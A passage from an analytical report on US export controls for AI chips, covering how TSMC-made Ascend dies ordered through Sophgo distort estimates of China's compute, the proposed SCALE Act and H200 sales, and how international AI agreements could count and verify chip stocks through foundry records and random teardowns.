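The industry's main complaint is that the rule is too broad. A source told Nikkei Asia that the rule went "far beyond only chips for data centers" and reached phone processors, autonomous driving and consumer electronics, and that the delays would hurt start-ups in many Asian countries. A lawyer briefed on the changes told the Financial Times that TSMC and Samsung now need licences even for Chinese phone processors. The complaint has merit for these chips. At 7 nm-class density, a processor the size of the Kirin 9000s has less than a third of the 30 billion transistors that BIS had accepted as a safe limit, and there is no public evidence that anyone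 has used phone processors as a cover for AI chips.

The main burden of the rules may be delay. An industry insider told the Financial Times that Washington would very probably license phone chips in the end, but that waiting would seriously disrupt production. For the January 2025 rule, BIS expected 375 additional licence applications a year at 29.4 minutes each, or about 184 hours of paperwork a year for the whole industry. That figure leaves out the time finished wafers spend in storage while officials consider the applications, and it predates the change that extended the rules to Chinese phone chips.

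The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American chip industry trade body, submitted its *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) on the last day for comments. In one part, it commented on and asked questions about specific provisions of the foundry rule.

One argument for judging the customer is that every test of the chip has weaknesses. Customers can misstate performance, and foundries often can't check it. Transistor count is much harder to fake, but half a 910B would fall under the limit, and several small chips can share the work of one large one. Checking for HBM would also miss some AI chips if Epoch AI is right that Huawei's Ascend 950PR doesn't use it. Lowering the transistor limit would catch more AI chips at first, but it would also catch phone processors as nodes improve. A 105 mm² phone chip would reach 30 billion transistors at about 286 million per square millimetre,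 a little over three times the 7 nm-class density.

A foundry can check a designer's nationality and ownership without evaluating the chip design. Such a check would have stopped the Sophgo order, since Sophgo never hid that it was Chinese. It also puts the decision with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which may know things about a customer that TSMC does not. BIS had already moved in this direction in January 2025. It still accepts an approved designer's own figures for a chip's performance, so the vetting limits which designers' figures a foundry may rely on.

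The drawback is that a proxy buyer can disguise its identity as well as its chip. A company with hidden Chinese backing and headquarters in an allied country could become an authorized designer by agreeing to the reporting requirements, at least until BIS examined its application for approval. The vetting form might expose a crude front company, but probably not one with real products and a history, as Sophgo had. The transistor count would be a useful second check on such a customer, but the rule no longer requires it once the designer is approved or authorized. A large die from a little-known designer should prompt questions wherever the designer has its headquarters.

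The November change seems justified for large chips from Chinese designers but hard to justify for small ones. BIS could keep most of the benefit by exempting packages that have well below 30 billion transistors, contain no HBM and come from a trusted packaging company, and by raising the transistor limit as phone chips grow denser. Granting phone makers licences promptly would have a similar effect, but they would have to apply for every product.

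Long delays could also affect how many Ascends Huawei can make. If Xiaomi and Oppo cannot get chips from TSMC and turn to SMIC, they will compete with Huawei for the same wafers. That would slow Ascend production, but it would also give SMIC more revenue to expand with.

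## What a wrong process node does to a count of compute by silicon area

Analysts who thought SMIC made the Ascend 910B got its foundry wrong, and therefore its exact process node. How much this error distorts a count of compute depends on whether the count starts from factories, finished chips or wafers.

### The accounting formula

Node-adjusted area accounting multiplies two quantities:

C = A × k

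Compute is C = A × k, where C is measured here in TPP, A is the total area of working compute dies in square millimetres, and k is the compute per square millimetre on their process node. If a country holds chips from several nodes, the analyst calculates A × k for each node and adds the results.

An analyst who can count the chips gets A from the number of dies, N, and the area of each, a:

A = N × a

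An analyst who can see only a factory has to infer A from the number of wafers it processed, W, the number of dies that fit on a wafer, D, and the yield, Y:

A = W × D × Y × a

The most widely used estimate is that TSMC made about 2.9 million dies (N) to Sophgo's order. Each has an area (a) of 666 mm², so the total is about 1.93 billion mm² of silicon. Huawei rates its top 910B model at a TPP of 6,400, or 9.6 per mm² of die area (k). Multiplying k by the total area gives 18.6 billion TPP. This is an upper bound because Huawei sells many 910Bs with some cores switched off.

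k is harder to pin down than the area because it depends on more than transistor density. Huawei's move of its main calculating unit from 12 nm to N7+, described earlier, raised the unit's compute per square millimetre more than fivefold, because the unit ran twice as fast as well as shrinking.

Compute per mm² also depends on the chip's design. The fastest version of the original Ascend 910 reached 11.2 TPP per mm², 17% more than the newer, redesigned 910B, though TSMC made both dies on 7 nm-class processes. An analyst who knew the process node but took k from the older chip would still overcount the 910B's compute by 17%.

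### Three counts of the same dies

The table compares three ways of counting the 2.9 million dies against estimates of what happened. The compute figures use the top 910B rating.

| Method | Dies recorded | Compute recorded | Wafers credited to SMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates of what happened | 2.9 million | 18.6 billion TPP | 0 |
| Watch only Chinese factories | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Count the chips and assume SMIC's node | 2.9 million | 16.0 billion TPP, if TSMC used N6 | not calculated |
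| Count the chips and work back to wafers at a 40% yield | 2.9 million | 18.6 billion TPP | about 90,600 |

An analyst who watches only Chinese factories misses all of these dies, because TSMC processed the wafers in Taiwan. If SMIC made only its minimum share of 910B-type dies through 2026, estimated earlier at 18 to 25%, even a perfect count of its wafers would miss at least three quarters of the total. That count would still be correct about what Chinese factories can make, and would be wrong only as an estimate of what China holds.

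Counting Huawei's chips gives the right silicon area whichever foundry made them. Wrongly assuming that SMIC made the dies affects only k, and the error is small because the two foundries' 7 nm-class processes have similar densities. STEEL Team and colleagues put TSMC's N6 at 107.7 million transistors per mm² and SMIC's N+3 at 113.4 million. Scaling the N+3 figure by the cell heights and gate pitches of N+3 and N+2 gives about 93 million for N+2, close to the 89 million that Jones estimated for SMIC's earliest 7 nm process. The same scaling reproduces the published N6 figure.

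It is not public which of its 7 nm processes TSMC used for the die. If it used N6, the analyst's total is about 14% too low. If it used N7, its original 7 nm process, the error may be close to zero, since N+2 is reputedly a close copy of N7, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*.

Fourteen percent of the stock is about 2.6 billion TPP, or 400,000 dies, enough for 200,000 Ascend 910Cs before packaging losses. Kessler expected Huawei to make that many chips in all of 2025. The uncertainty about how many dies Huawei received is larger than this amount.

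The analyst could avoid this error by calculating k as the 910B's own rated TPP divided by its area. The total for the 910B would then be right even with the wrong node. But the analyst would record 9.6 as SMIC's k when it came from a TSMC die, and would apply it to chips that SMIC made. If density were the only difference between N6 and N+2, this would overstate the compute of the SMIC chips by 16%.

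The error is larger when an analyst works back from chips to wafers. An analyst who counts 2.9 million dies, wrongly attributes them to SMIC, and assumes 80 candidate dies per wafer and a 40% yield would conclude that SMIC processed 90,600 wafers. TSMC probably processed about 50,000, based on the wafer price assumed earlier, so the analyst's estimate is about 80% too high.

This error doesn't affect the compute already counted, because the analyst started from the number of chips, but it can distort forecasts based on the wafer figure. If SMIC's yield rose to 60%, the analyst would expect another 90,600 wafers to give 4.35 million dies, but SMIC may never have had the capacity to process that many wafers for Ascends.

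Using the wrong yield to convert wafers to chips also causes a large error. An inspector who had TSMC's records for 50,000 wafers but applied SMIC's 40% yield would infer 1.6 million good dies, 45% too few. Yield is a bigger problem than density here because the estimated yields of TSMC and SMIC differ by a factor of 1.8, while N6 is only 1.16 times as dense as N+2.

### When the node matters more: a hypothetical 5 nm-class die

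The error in k would be larger if a proxy buyer had obtained dies from a more advanced process. Suppose Sophgo had ordered dies of the same size on TSMC's 5 nm process, N5. STEEL Team and colleagues' comparisons imply a density of about 138 million transistors per mm² for N5. The table shows the error in compute if k is proportional to density.

| Process that really made the die | Density (million per mm²) | Error if the analyst assumes SMIC N+2 | Error if the analyst assumes SMIC N+3 |
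|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | 93 | none | +22% |
| TSMC N6 | 108 | −14% | +5% |
| TSMC N5 (hypothetical Ascend die) | 138 | −33% | −18% |

In the hypothetical case, an analyst who assumed N+2 would miss a third of the compute. If the real 910B is an N6 die, the missing compute would equal that of about 1.2 million 910B dies, three times the shortfall in the N6 case.

TechInsights found that two Kirin phone processors, TSMC's Kirin 9000 and SMIC's 9000s, are almost the same size. At the densities in the table, the Kirin 9000 has room for about 14.5 billion transistors and the 9000s for 9.9 billion, a difference that area alone doesn't show. If SemiAnalysis is right that Huawei still gets a 5 nm data-centre processor from TSMC, the hypothetical is less far-fetched than it sounds, though that processor is not an AI chip.

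Process names can also cause the opposite error, an overcount. SMIC's N+3 followed its 7 nm processes, so an analyst might enter it as "5 nm". TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* found it significantly less scaled than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Treating N+3 as equal to N5 would overcount the compute of an N+3 chip by about 22%. This matters for the Ascend 950, which Epoch AI believes SMIC makes on N+3.

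Density may also understate the benefit of a better process. STEEL Team and colleagues concluded that N+3 matches N6 in density but not in maturity or cost, and that Huawei's phone processor trails well behind chips made on newer nodes. In their comparison, an Apple efficiency core delivers 20% more integer performance than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's core design. For a data-centre chip, where heat limits the clock speed, the part due to the process would raise k above what the density ratio suggests.

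### How a stock becomes a rate

Attributing the dies to SMIC distorts forecasts as well as estimates for existing chips. Forecasts are affected because TSMC delivered a finite number of dies, while SMIC can keep producing them.

If Huawei uses up a stock of S dies over T years while SMIC supplies r dies a year, observers see Huawei use S/T + r dies a year. An analyst who thinks SMIC made all of them expects SMIC to keep up that rate, but supply falls to r once the stock is gone. The forecast is then too high by S/T dies a year, which adds up to S dies after another T years.

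If Huawei used 2.9 million TSMC dies over two years, the forecast would be 1.45 million dies a year too high, or 9.3 billion TPP at the top 910B rating. After two more years, the analyst would have credited China with another 2.9 million dies that nobody made. Using the wrong density for N6 makes the count 14% too low, but that percentage does not grow over time.

This simple model holds SMIC's output constant, but SMIC has been expanding. Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 implies that Huawei will ship about 1.4 billion mm² of compute dies, at 400 mm² per Ascend 950 die. SemiAnalysis's estimates for 2025 imply about 1 billion mm². Huawei's total could therefore keep growing after the TSMC dies run out, and an analyst who never knew about them would notice nothing wrong.

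That analyst would still overestimate SMIC's past output and could then underestimate how fast it can expand. If most of the 2025 dies came from TSMC, SMIC started from a much lower level than the analyst would think and has grown much faster. The 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would alone need almost 0.9 billion mm² from SMIC in 2026. This inference about growth depends on Epoch AI being right about both the number of 950s and who makes them.

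### A limit based on what China can produce

US lawmakers have proposed basing an export limit on such an estimate. In a letter of 25 August 2025, the House Select Committee on China (2025) asked Lutnick to adopt a "rolling technical threshold". The United States would sell China only chips that were at most marginally better than the most advanced chip China could "domestically produce at scale" (House Select Committee on China, press release about the letter, *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*, 2025).

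The letter proposed measuring chips by TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. It would have based the threshold on a yearly intelligence assessment of China's capability and capacity. It also proposed capping China's total compute at 10% of the US total, counting China's own production and the chips sold to it.

Moolenaar's letter named the Ascend 910C as China's leading AI chip in both quality and quantity. But the teardowns described earlier indicate that TSMC made its compute dies. If officials had treated the 910C as the domestic chip, the threshold would have started from a TPP of up to 12,800, twice that of the 910B. The threshold would also have depended on dies that Huawei could not reorder.

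The letter also gave the department's projection that Huawei could "indigenously manufacture" at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025. That wording is some evidence that the projection left out chips Huawei was assembling from TSMC dies, though "indigenously" may be Moolenaar's own word.

Leaving those chips out would change how many chips China could import under the 10% cap. The letter put American companies' purchases for 2025 at about 14 million AI chips, so a rough cap on that year's additions would be 1.4 million. Counting 200,000 Ascends would leave room for 1.2 million imported chips, while counting 805,000, SemiAnalysis's estimate, would leave room for about 600,000. This comparison wrongly treats all chips as equally powerful, and the proposed cap was on total compute rather than one year's chips.

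Moolenaar introduced the *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act*, or SCALE Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April 2026. The bill defines "indigenous production" as hardware designed by an entity of concern and physically fabricated in China. Chinese-designed chips fabricated by foundries outside the countries of concern do not count.

The bill would cap exported chips at 110% of the performance of the best qualifying Chinese chip. To qualify, a chip must be in sustained serial production at a volume that could meet at least 25% of the yearly demand for AI hardware among entities of concern. If no chip qualifies, the Commerce Department would follow a policy of denying licences.

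Whether the TPP limit is above zero could depend on where the dies were made. If demand had been 2 million chips in 2025, for example, SemiAnalysis's estimate of 653,000 910Cs would have exceeded the 500,000 needed to qualify, and the limit would have been up to 14,080, or 110% of the 910C's 12,800. But if SMIC had supplied the dies for fewer than 500,000 of them, the 910C would not have qualified, and if no other chip had either, the policy would have been denial.

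A mistake could also be hard to undo. The bill would let the limit fall between assessments only if the Secretary of Commerce told Congress in writing that a reduction was needed to address a specific national security threat. An assessment that counted TSMC's dies as SMIC's could therefore set a limit that stayed in place after Huawei had used up the dies.

The bill uses a separate measure for the total. It presumes denial for any export that would bring the AI hardware installed in the countries of concern, or accessible to their entities from elsewhere, above 5% of the American total. A TSMC-made Ascend would count toward this 5% but not toward the domestic measure, which is right for the purpose of each. The total leaves out dies in storage because Huawei has not installed them anywhere.

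The bill has not been tested in practice. As of June 2026, the American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026), listed the bill's introduction as the only action.

### The dispute over H200 sales

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 AI chip to China for a 25% fee. He argued that the sales would keep American firms ahead by cutting demand for Chinese chips, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales* (2025). The strength of that argument depends partly on how many chips China can make.

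According to a Bloomberg report quoted in a 12 December letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025), the decision took into account estimates that Huawei's capacity to make the 910C would rise to "a few million" in 2026. Officials had also found that CloudMatrix 384, a Huawei system that links 384 of these chips, performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72.

Moolenaar replied in the letter that CloudMatrix uses more than five times as many chips as the Nvidia system. More importantly, he pointed out that the 910C's compute dies and memory had come from Taiwan and South Korea. China would now have to rely on domestic production, and he thought it "far from clear" that the country could make the chip "at scale, or even at all".

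He was right to treat the TSMC dies as a stock, because Huawei can use them only once. At a 75% packaging yield, they are enough for about 1.09 million 910Cs, or some 2,800 CloudMatrix systems. It is unclear how officials arrived at "a few million", so they may have expected SMIC to expand rather than mistaken the TSMC dies for SMIC's output.

Either way, the estimate looks much too high. Even 2 million 910Cs would need 5.3 million compute dies at that packaging yield. At a 40% die yield, SMIC would need about 167,000 wafers to make them, which is more than eight months of its entire 7 nm output at the late-2024 rate. SMIC might manage that if it expanded quickly, but Huawei would also need about 21 million HBM stacks. By SemiAnalysis's estimates, past imports and Chinese production in 2026 would together supply only about 15 million. Epoch AI forecasts 430,000 910Cs for that year.

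Moolenaar went too far in doubting that China could make the 910C at all. SMIC was reportedly already making 910B dies, and a 910C needs only two of them. The evidence that TSMC made most of the early dies does not show that SMIC's output is close to zero.

A rule allowing sales only of chips no better than those China makes would probably have ruled out the H200. In a letter published by Rep. Amo's office, members of Congress wrote that no Chinese chip would match the H200's processing power before 2028. Others could reasonably argue for selling China better chips than it makes, but they would have to do so without relying on a forecast of several million 910Cs.

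### Performance limits that need no process node

One way to avoid this problem is to stop estimating compute from area. A laboratory can measure the speed of a finished chip, and multiplying TPP by the number of chips gives total compute without requiring anyone to know which foundry made the die.

US policy on the H200 relies largely on performance limits that do not depend on the process node or on what China can make. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, allows case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The TPP limit is about 64% above the TPP of a 910C whose two dies both reach the top 910B rating.

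BIS requires an independent American laboratory to confirm the specifications the exporter reports for each shipment, which the laboratory may do by testing a representative sample. Exports of a product to China may not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States.

For finished chips that an inspector can test and count, this method is better than area accounting because it avoids the errors in density, yield and foundry described above. But it works for the H200 because the exporter needs a licence and has to present the chips. Huawei had no such reason to present its Ascends.

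Performance limits are also hard to apply before chips are finished, because nobody can test the speed of a wafer or of bare dies like the ones Sophgo ordered. Inspectors who counted only finished chips would miss any dies still in storage. Counting by silicon area would at least give an estimate of those dies' potential performance.

A limit on individual chips also doesn't limit total compute. In his August letter, Moolenaar warned of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips", meaning that China could buy many weaker chips and link them together. A limit on total TPP solves this only if someone knows how many chips there are. BIS can require that information from exporters, but estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of four.

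TPP also does not show whether chips come from a repeatable supply or a fixed stock. A 910C with two TSMC dies can have the same TPP as one with two SMIC dies, so the total could be exactly right while a forecast based on it was badly wrong. As the SCALE Act shows, a limit expressed in performance may still depend on where the chips were made.

A foundry that knows a die's area and process node can also check the speed a customer declares, rather than take the customer's word for it. Suppose a customer declared a TPP of 1,500 for a 666 mm² die on a 7 nm-class process. That would be 2.3 TPP per mm², less than a quarter of the 910B's figure. The customer might have a good explanation, such as a die filled mostly with memory, but the foundry would have reason to ask.

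### Performance density

US export rules already combine speed with area through performance density, which the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Performance density is a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by its "applicable die area", which counts only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, not older, flat ones.

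Performance density addressed a weakness in the original limit of 4,800 TPP. CSET explained that officials may have worried that Chinese companies could train large AI models on larger numbers of chips below that limit. Lowering it to 1,600 would have caught those chips, but it would also have caught discontinued data-centre chips and gaming chips that the government did not want to control. Adding performance density as a second condition let BIS lower the TPP limit and still exclude many less advanced chips. According to Export Compliance Daily, one level of the controls applies at a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The strictest level starts at a performance density of 5.92.

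Performance density is the k in the accounting formula, measured on a particular chip. It is 9.6 for the 910B, for a 910C with two top-rated dies, and for the half-sized 910B discussed earlier.

The measure still depends on the process node, but only on whether the transistors are planar. Mistaking a TSMC 7 nm die for a SMIC one would make no difference, since both processes use fins. The measure can help classify a chip. But it counts a square millimetre of 16 nm silicon the same as a square millimetre of 5 nm silicon, so adding up applicable die area would give a poor estimate of a country's compute.

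Counting all non-planar area equally also lets designers lower a chip's performance density by adding area. At its 2019 rating, the original Ascend 910 has a performance density of 9.0 if only its compute die counts. Its input-output die, which CSET put on a 16 nm process, would also count because it is a logic die with non-planar transistors, and including it reduces the figure to 6.6. About 70 mm² more non-planar silicon would take the chip below 5.92 without changing its TPP.

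## How an agreement could count foreign-made and older chips

If the United States and China agreed to limit the AI compute each of them has, the agreement would have to say whether a die counts against the party that made it, ordered it or holds it. In the Ascend case, TSMC made the dies in Taiwan, Sophgo ordered them, and Huawei very probably holds whatever is left.

### Maker, buyer or holder

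If an agreement counted chips against the country that made them, all 2.9 million dies would count against Taiwan and none against China. At the top 910B rating, they amount to 18.6 billion TPP, about as much as 1.16 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule would distort the count of American compute just as badly. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*), so Taiwan would be credited with most of the world's AI compute. An inspector who adds up the output of a country's factories is implicitly applying this rule, though nobody would choose it to limit how much compute countries have.

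A rule that assigns chips to the buyer's country gives the right national total in this case because Sophgo is Chinese. If Huawei had used a proxy buyer headquartered in Singapore, the dies would have counted against Singapore. The buyer information also goes out of date whenever someone resells a chip.

A holder rule counts the dies against China from the day they arrive, whoever made or ordered them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) mentions a version in which every state takes responsibility for all the chips within its borders and continually demonstrates this to the others. It calls this version technically simple but politically challenging, and leaves it for future work.

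| Rule | Where the Sophgo dies count | If the proxy had been in Singapore | What an inspector has to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Taiwan | Taiwan | Which foundry made the die |
| Buyer | China | Singapore | Who placed the order |
| Holder | China | China, once the dies arrive there | Where the die is now |

The holder rule is the best of these for a limit on compute, although the parties would have to decide how to count chips that a Chinese company owns or rents abroad. A rule based on borders would count those chips against the host country. The parties must all use the same rule. If China declared only what its own foundries had made, and Taiwan declared only what was on its territory, neither total would include the Sophgo dies.

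The holder rule works only if someone finds the dies or the holder admits to having them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring large AI training runs, describes a chain of custody that would partly solve this. Wafers and dies would be tracked from the foundry to the final owner, and the last known holder would be responsible for any that went missing. Based on TSMC's shipping records, that would be Sophgo for 2.9 million dies. Sophgo would have to produce them or name the firm that received them, and nobody would need to prove how they reached Huawei. But a chain of custody only covers dies shipped after it begins, so a new one would miss these, which TSMC stopped shipping in October 2024.

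### Dies that no data-centre count would find

Any agreement will start with a pre-agreement stock of chips and dies that already exist when the limit takes effect. In Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme, states declare their existing chips on joining, which brings most of them under control. Inspectors then search for any the states left out. If the agreement also controls new production, inspectors have to find the undeclared chips only once.

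The search methods target working data centres. Satellites can detect the cooling equipment of a facility with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws around 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one satellite-image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container and looks like any other building with air conditioning.

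Bare dies need no cooling or power. The 50,000 wafers that Sophgo may have bought would fill about 2,000 shipping boxes, each holding 25 wafers and measuring roughly 40 by 35 by 35 cm, so they would fit in two or three 12-metre containers. Packaged and running, the same dies would draw more than a gigawatt even if they were as efficient as H100s.

Location checks on the chips themselves don't help either. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a method that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to trusted servers. IAPS notes that this reveals little while chips are being shipped or stored in a warehouse. The method can't locate a bare die at all, because a bare die can't respond to servers.

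Suppose the agreement had taken effect on 1 January 2025. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei made 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, which would have used 0.6 to 1 million compute dies, including packaging losses. If those were the only TSMC dies Huawei had used, 1.9 to 2.3 million had not yet been packaged, and a perfect count of finished chips would have missed between two thirds and four fifths of the TSMC dies. The same count in late 2026 might miss almost none, because forecasters expected Huawei to have used up the dies by then.

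How much a gap in a chip declaration matters depends on the training limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. A top-rated 910B does 400 trillion operations per second, so about 970 of them running at full speed for a month would reach the limit. At a third of full speed, which is more realistic, it would take about 2,900. A declaration covering 99% of the Sophgo dies would leave out 29,000, ten times as many as a violator would need.

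Two other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison set the ban at 10^27 operations. Reaching that in a month at a third of full speed would take 2.9 million dies, the entire stock. Under that limit, inspectors could tolerate an initial count that missed several per cent of the dies, unless the violator was willing to train for a year or more.

The parties also have to decide how to count bare dies. Counting them at their potential speed from the first day is simple, but it includes compute that a party can't use until it has HBM. Exempting old stock would reward hoarding and, if the start date were known in advance, invite a rush like Samsung's reported HBM sales to China just before the US memory controls took full effect. It would be better for each party to declare its dies at the start and add them to its total as it packages them. Inspectors would then have to watch packaging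 plants, which Shavit notes are less concentrated than wafer factories.

### What the treaty proposals cover

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on chips in data centres and on new production. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations, six include tracking of chip production, and three include inspections of chip factories. Their comparison has no category for unpackaged dies.

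*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) is one of the three papers that include factory inspections. Inspectors would determine how many chips a plant makes and of what kind, and could check their findings against the plant's floor area and number of lithography machines. Only inspectors at TSMC could have counted Sophgo's wafers, and a treaty between the United States and China would not give anyone the right to enter a factory in Taiwan.

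Shavit's proposal avoids this gap by having an international consortium monitor every advanced plant in the world. Fewer than two dozen plants could make chips at 14 nm or below in 2023. The consortium would have counted the wafers correctly but recorded them as Sophgo's, since Sophgo was the customer.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) comes closer to addressing the problem of the false customer. Under its proposal, factory inspectors would audit inventory, interview employees, and look for unauthorized distribution as well as unauthorized production. An inspector with that mandate could have asked TSMC why a little-known designer needed so many 666 mm² dies.

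Wasil and colleagues also propose watching customs data for surges in AI hardware beyond what a region's declared facilities need, and watching bank records for large purchases. They acknowledge that local manufacturing and older chips get around the customs checks, and that shell companies get around the financial monitoring.

Proposals for dealing with existing chips range from acknowledging the problem to setting detailed duties. Shavit wrote that hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already been sold and that governments might be unable to locate them. Shavit's scheme could not reliably detect training runs small enough to be done on these unmonitored chips. Wasil and colleagues suggest retrofitting or phasing out "legacy hardware" that lacks the necessary security features. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also expect existing chips to be a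 challenge, and think inspectors might verify their owners and locations retroactively.

A registry could cover old chips as well as new ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes one for the United States and its allies that would track state-of-the-art chips from fabrication to destruction. Harack and colleagues warn that a registry needs a reliable identifier for each chip, though they think adhesive glitter and photographs might be enough if inspectors update the registry only rarely. They leave supply-chain monitoring to other publications.

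The MIRI draft has the most specific duties. Parties would have 120 days to locate, inventory and consolidate their clusters of AI chips in monitored facilities, and would give at least 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken, defective and surplus chips would count as working ones until an international body certified their destruction. That principle suits the Sophgo dies well, because a die in storage also does no computing now but may later. But the duties apply to AI chips, so they would cover the stored dies only if the definition includes dies without memory or packaging.

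An earlier model treaty, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), goes further on storage. It would require states to report the locations and identifiers of their cutting-edge AI chips and of the machines that make them. Data-centre-quality chips could be kept only at production sites, data centres, storage sites and elimination facilities, apart from limited time in transit. Adding "wafers and dies" to the reporting list would bring the dies in Huawei's warehouse under such a treaty, but inspectors still would not know whether the declaration was complete.

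### How nuclear inspectors check an opening inventory

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has long faced this problem. Under its holder rule, states must declare all the nuclear material on their territory (Baker 2023), wherever it came from, and inspectors verify the accounts on site. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines the IAEA's methods one by one as possible models for AI.

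South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and submitted its inventory that autumn without mentioning that it had built nuclear weapons. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed in March 1993 that the country had made six and dismantled them before joining. Inspectors compared the declared uranium with years of operating records from the enrichment plants. They found no sign that the inventory was incomplete, although the figures for one plant did not balance exactly.

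North Korea's opening inventory failed the same kind of check. In May 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all at one time in 1990. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times, and the plutonium did not match the waste it had supposedly come from. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. The inspectors had good evidence that the declaration was wrong but could not establish how much plutonium was missing.

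Inspectors in both countries relied on traces left by production. For a die, the equivalent traces are the foundry's records, the customs entries, the packaging plant's logs and the memory used in the finished chips. Inspectors could also roughly date the plutonium, because it decays at a known rate. Dies can't be dated this way, so examining the silicon alone may not show whether a die was made in 2020 or 2023.

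The most important records of the Sophgo dies are in Taiwan, where the country making the declaration can't alter them. That would give inspectors an advantage they didn't have in North Korea.

South Africa's inventory was also useful before anyone admitted where the material had been. Under an AI agreement, Huawei could similarly be asked how many dies it has without being asked how it got them. A declaration that named the foundry would contradict Huawei's denials and could be used against Sophgo and TSMC. A party that can declare its stock without confessing to anything has less reason to hide it. But the other side would have to learn the dies' origin some other way if it wanted to forecast Chinese production.

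### Foundry records

TSMC's order and lot records would show how many wafers it made to Sophgo's design and when it shipped them. That count would replace an estimate based on a guessed wafer price. The records would not give the exact number of working dies, because that depends on test results the buyer may have kept, but they would set an upper limit. Fifty thousand wafers carry about 4 million candidate dies, and any figure the buyer declared, whether 2.9 million or 2 million, would have to be plausible given that total.

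The records could also cover individual chips. In the newsletter post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, nacicankaya writes that all modern processors have unique identifiers burnt into the silicon at the factory, and urges TSMC to make a cryptographic commitment to its list of them. TSMC would publish a short string computed from the list. The string would not reveal the list, but an inspector who was later shown the list could use the string to check that it had not been changed. An inspector who read the identifier on an Ascend could then look up its origin without destroying the chip. It is not public whether the Sophgo dies have such identifiers, or whether TSMC has a record of them.

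A commitment protects the list from later tampering, but it doesn't ensure that the customer named is the real one. TSMC's records presumably show Sophgo as the buyer. IAPS recommends stricter customer checks, including automated supply-chain analysis, to expose concealed ownership. An established firm such as Sophgo might still pass these checks, as it might pass the US vetting form.

A die's design is better evidence of who it was made for than the customer name on the order. A design match exposed the Sophgo order. An agreement could make such checks routine by having inspectors compare the large dies they find in each party's AI chips with the designs foundries have on file.

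It would be harder to decide whose figures to trust. TSMC is the main chip supplier to the United States and has been giving documents to the US government since 2024. Beijing could reasonably suspect Washington of inflating the number of dies, and Washington could suspect TSMC of understating it, because TSMC faces a penalty tied to the value of the sales. Nuclear inspectors handle a similar problem by comparing the shipper's figure with the receiver's. Here the receiver's figure would come partly from Sophgo's invoices and China's import records. If the two figures matched despite the parties' opposite interests, that would be strong evidence that the count was right, and a mismatch would at least show inspectors which shipments to examine.

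### Random teardowns

If foundry records are missing or disputed, inspectors can take chips apart and identify the foundry from the silicon. Each party would declare its chips, and the inspectors would choose some at random from the list.

If a share *q* of the chips contain TSMC dies, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips include none with TSMC dies is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one is therefore 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. The table gives the smallest *n* for which this chance is at least 95%.

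| Share of chips with TSMC dies | Random chips needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 25% | 11 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The required sample size barely depends on how many chips there are. Taking apart 299 of the 805,000 Ascends that SemiAnalysis estimates Huawei made in 2025 would destroy fewer than one in 2,500.

Finding one TSMC die is much easier than showing that TSMC made nearly all the dies. If ten out of ten sampled chips contain TSMC dies, the true share is probably above 74%, because at 74% that result would occur only about one time in 20. Raising that bound to 90% requires 29 out of 29, and raising it to 95% requires 59 out of 59.

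By the earlier estimates, SMIC's minimum share of the 910B-type dies is either up to 25% or at least 43%, depending on how many dies Huawei received from TSMC. A random sample of about 70 chips would be enough to tell those two shares apart, with a one-in-20 chance of error either way. The result would still depend on the estimates of Huawei's total output, but it would provide more information about SMIC than any source now public.

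This assumes a random sample, which the published teardowns probably were not. Inspectors might learn little more from opening 29 chips from a single server than from opening one. They would need to draw serial numbers from the whole declared list, covering different years and owners, and the party under inspection should not learn the numbers in advance.

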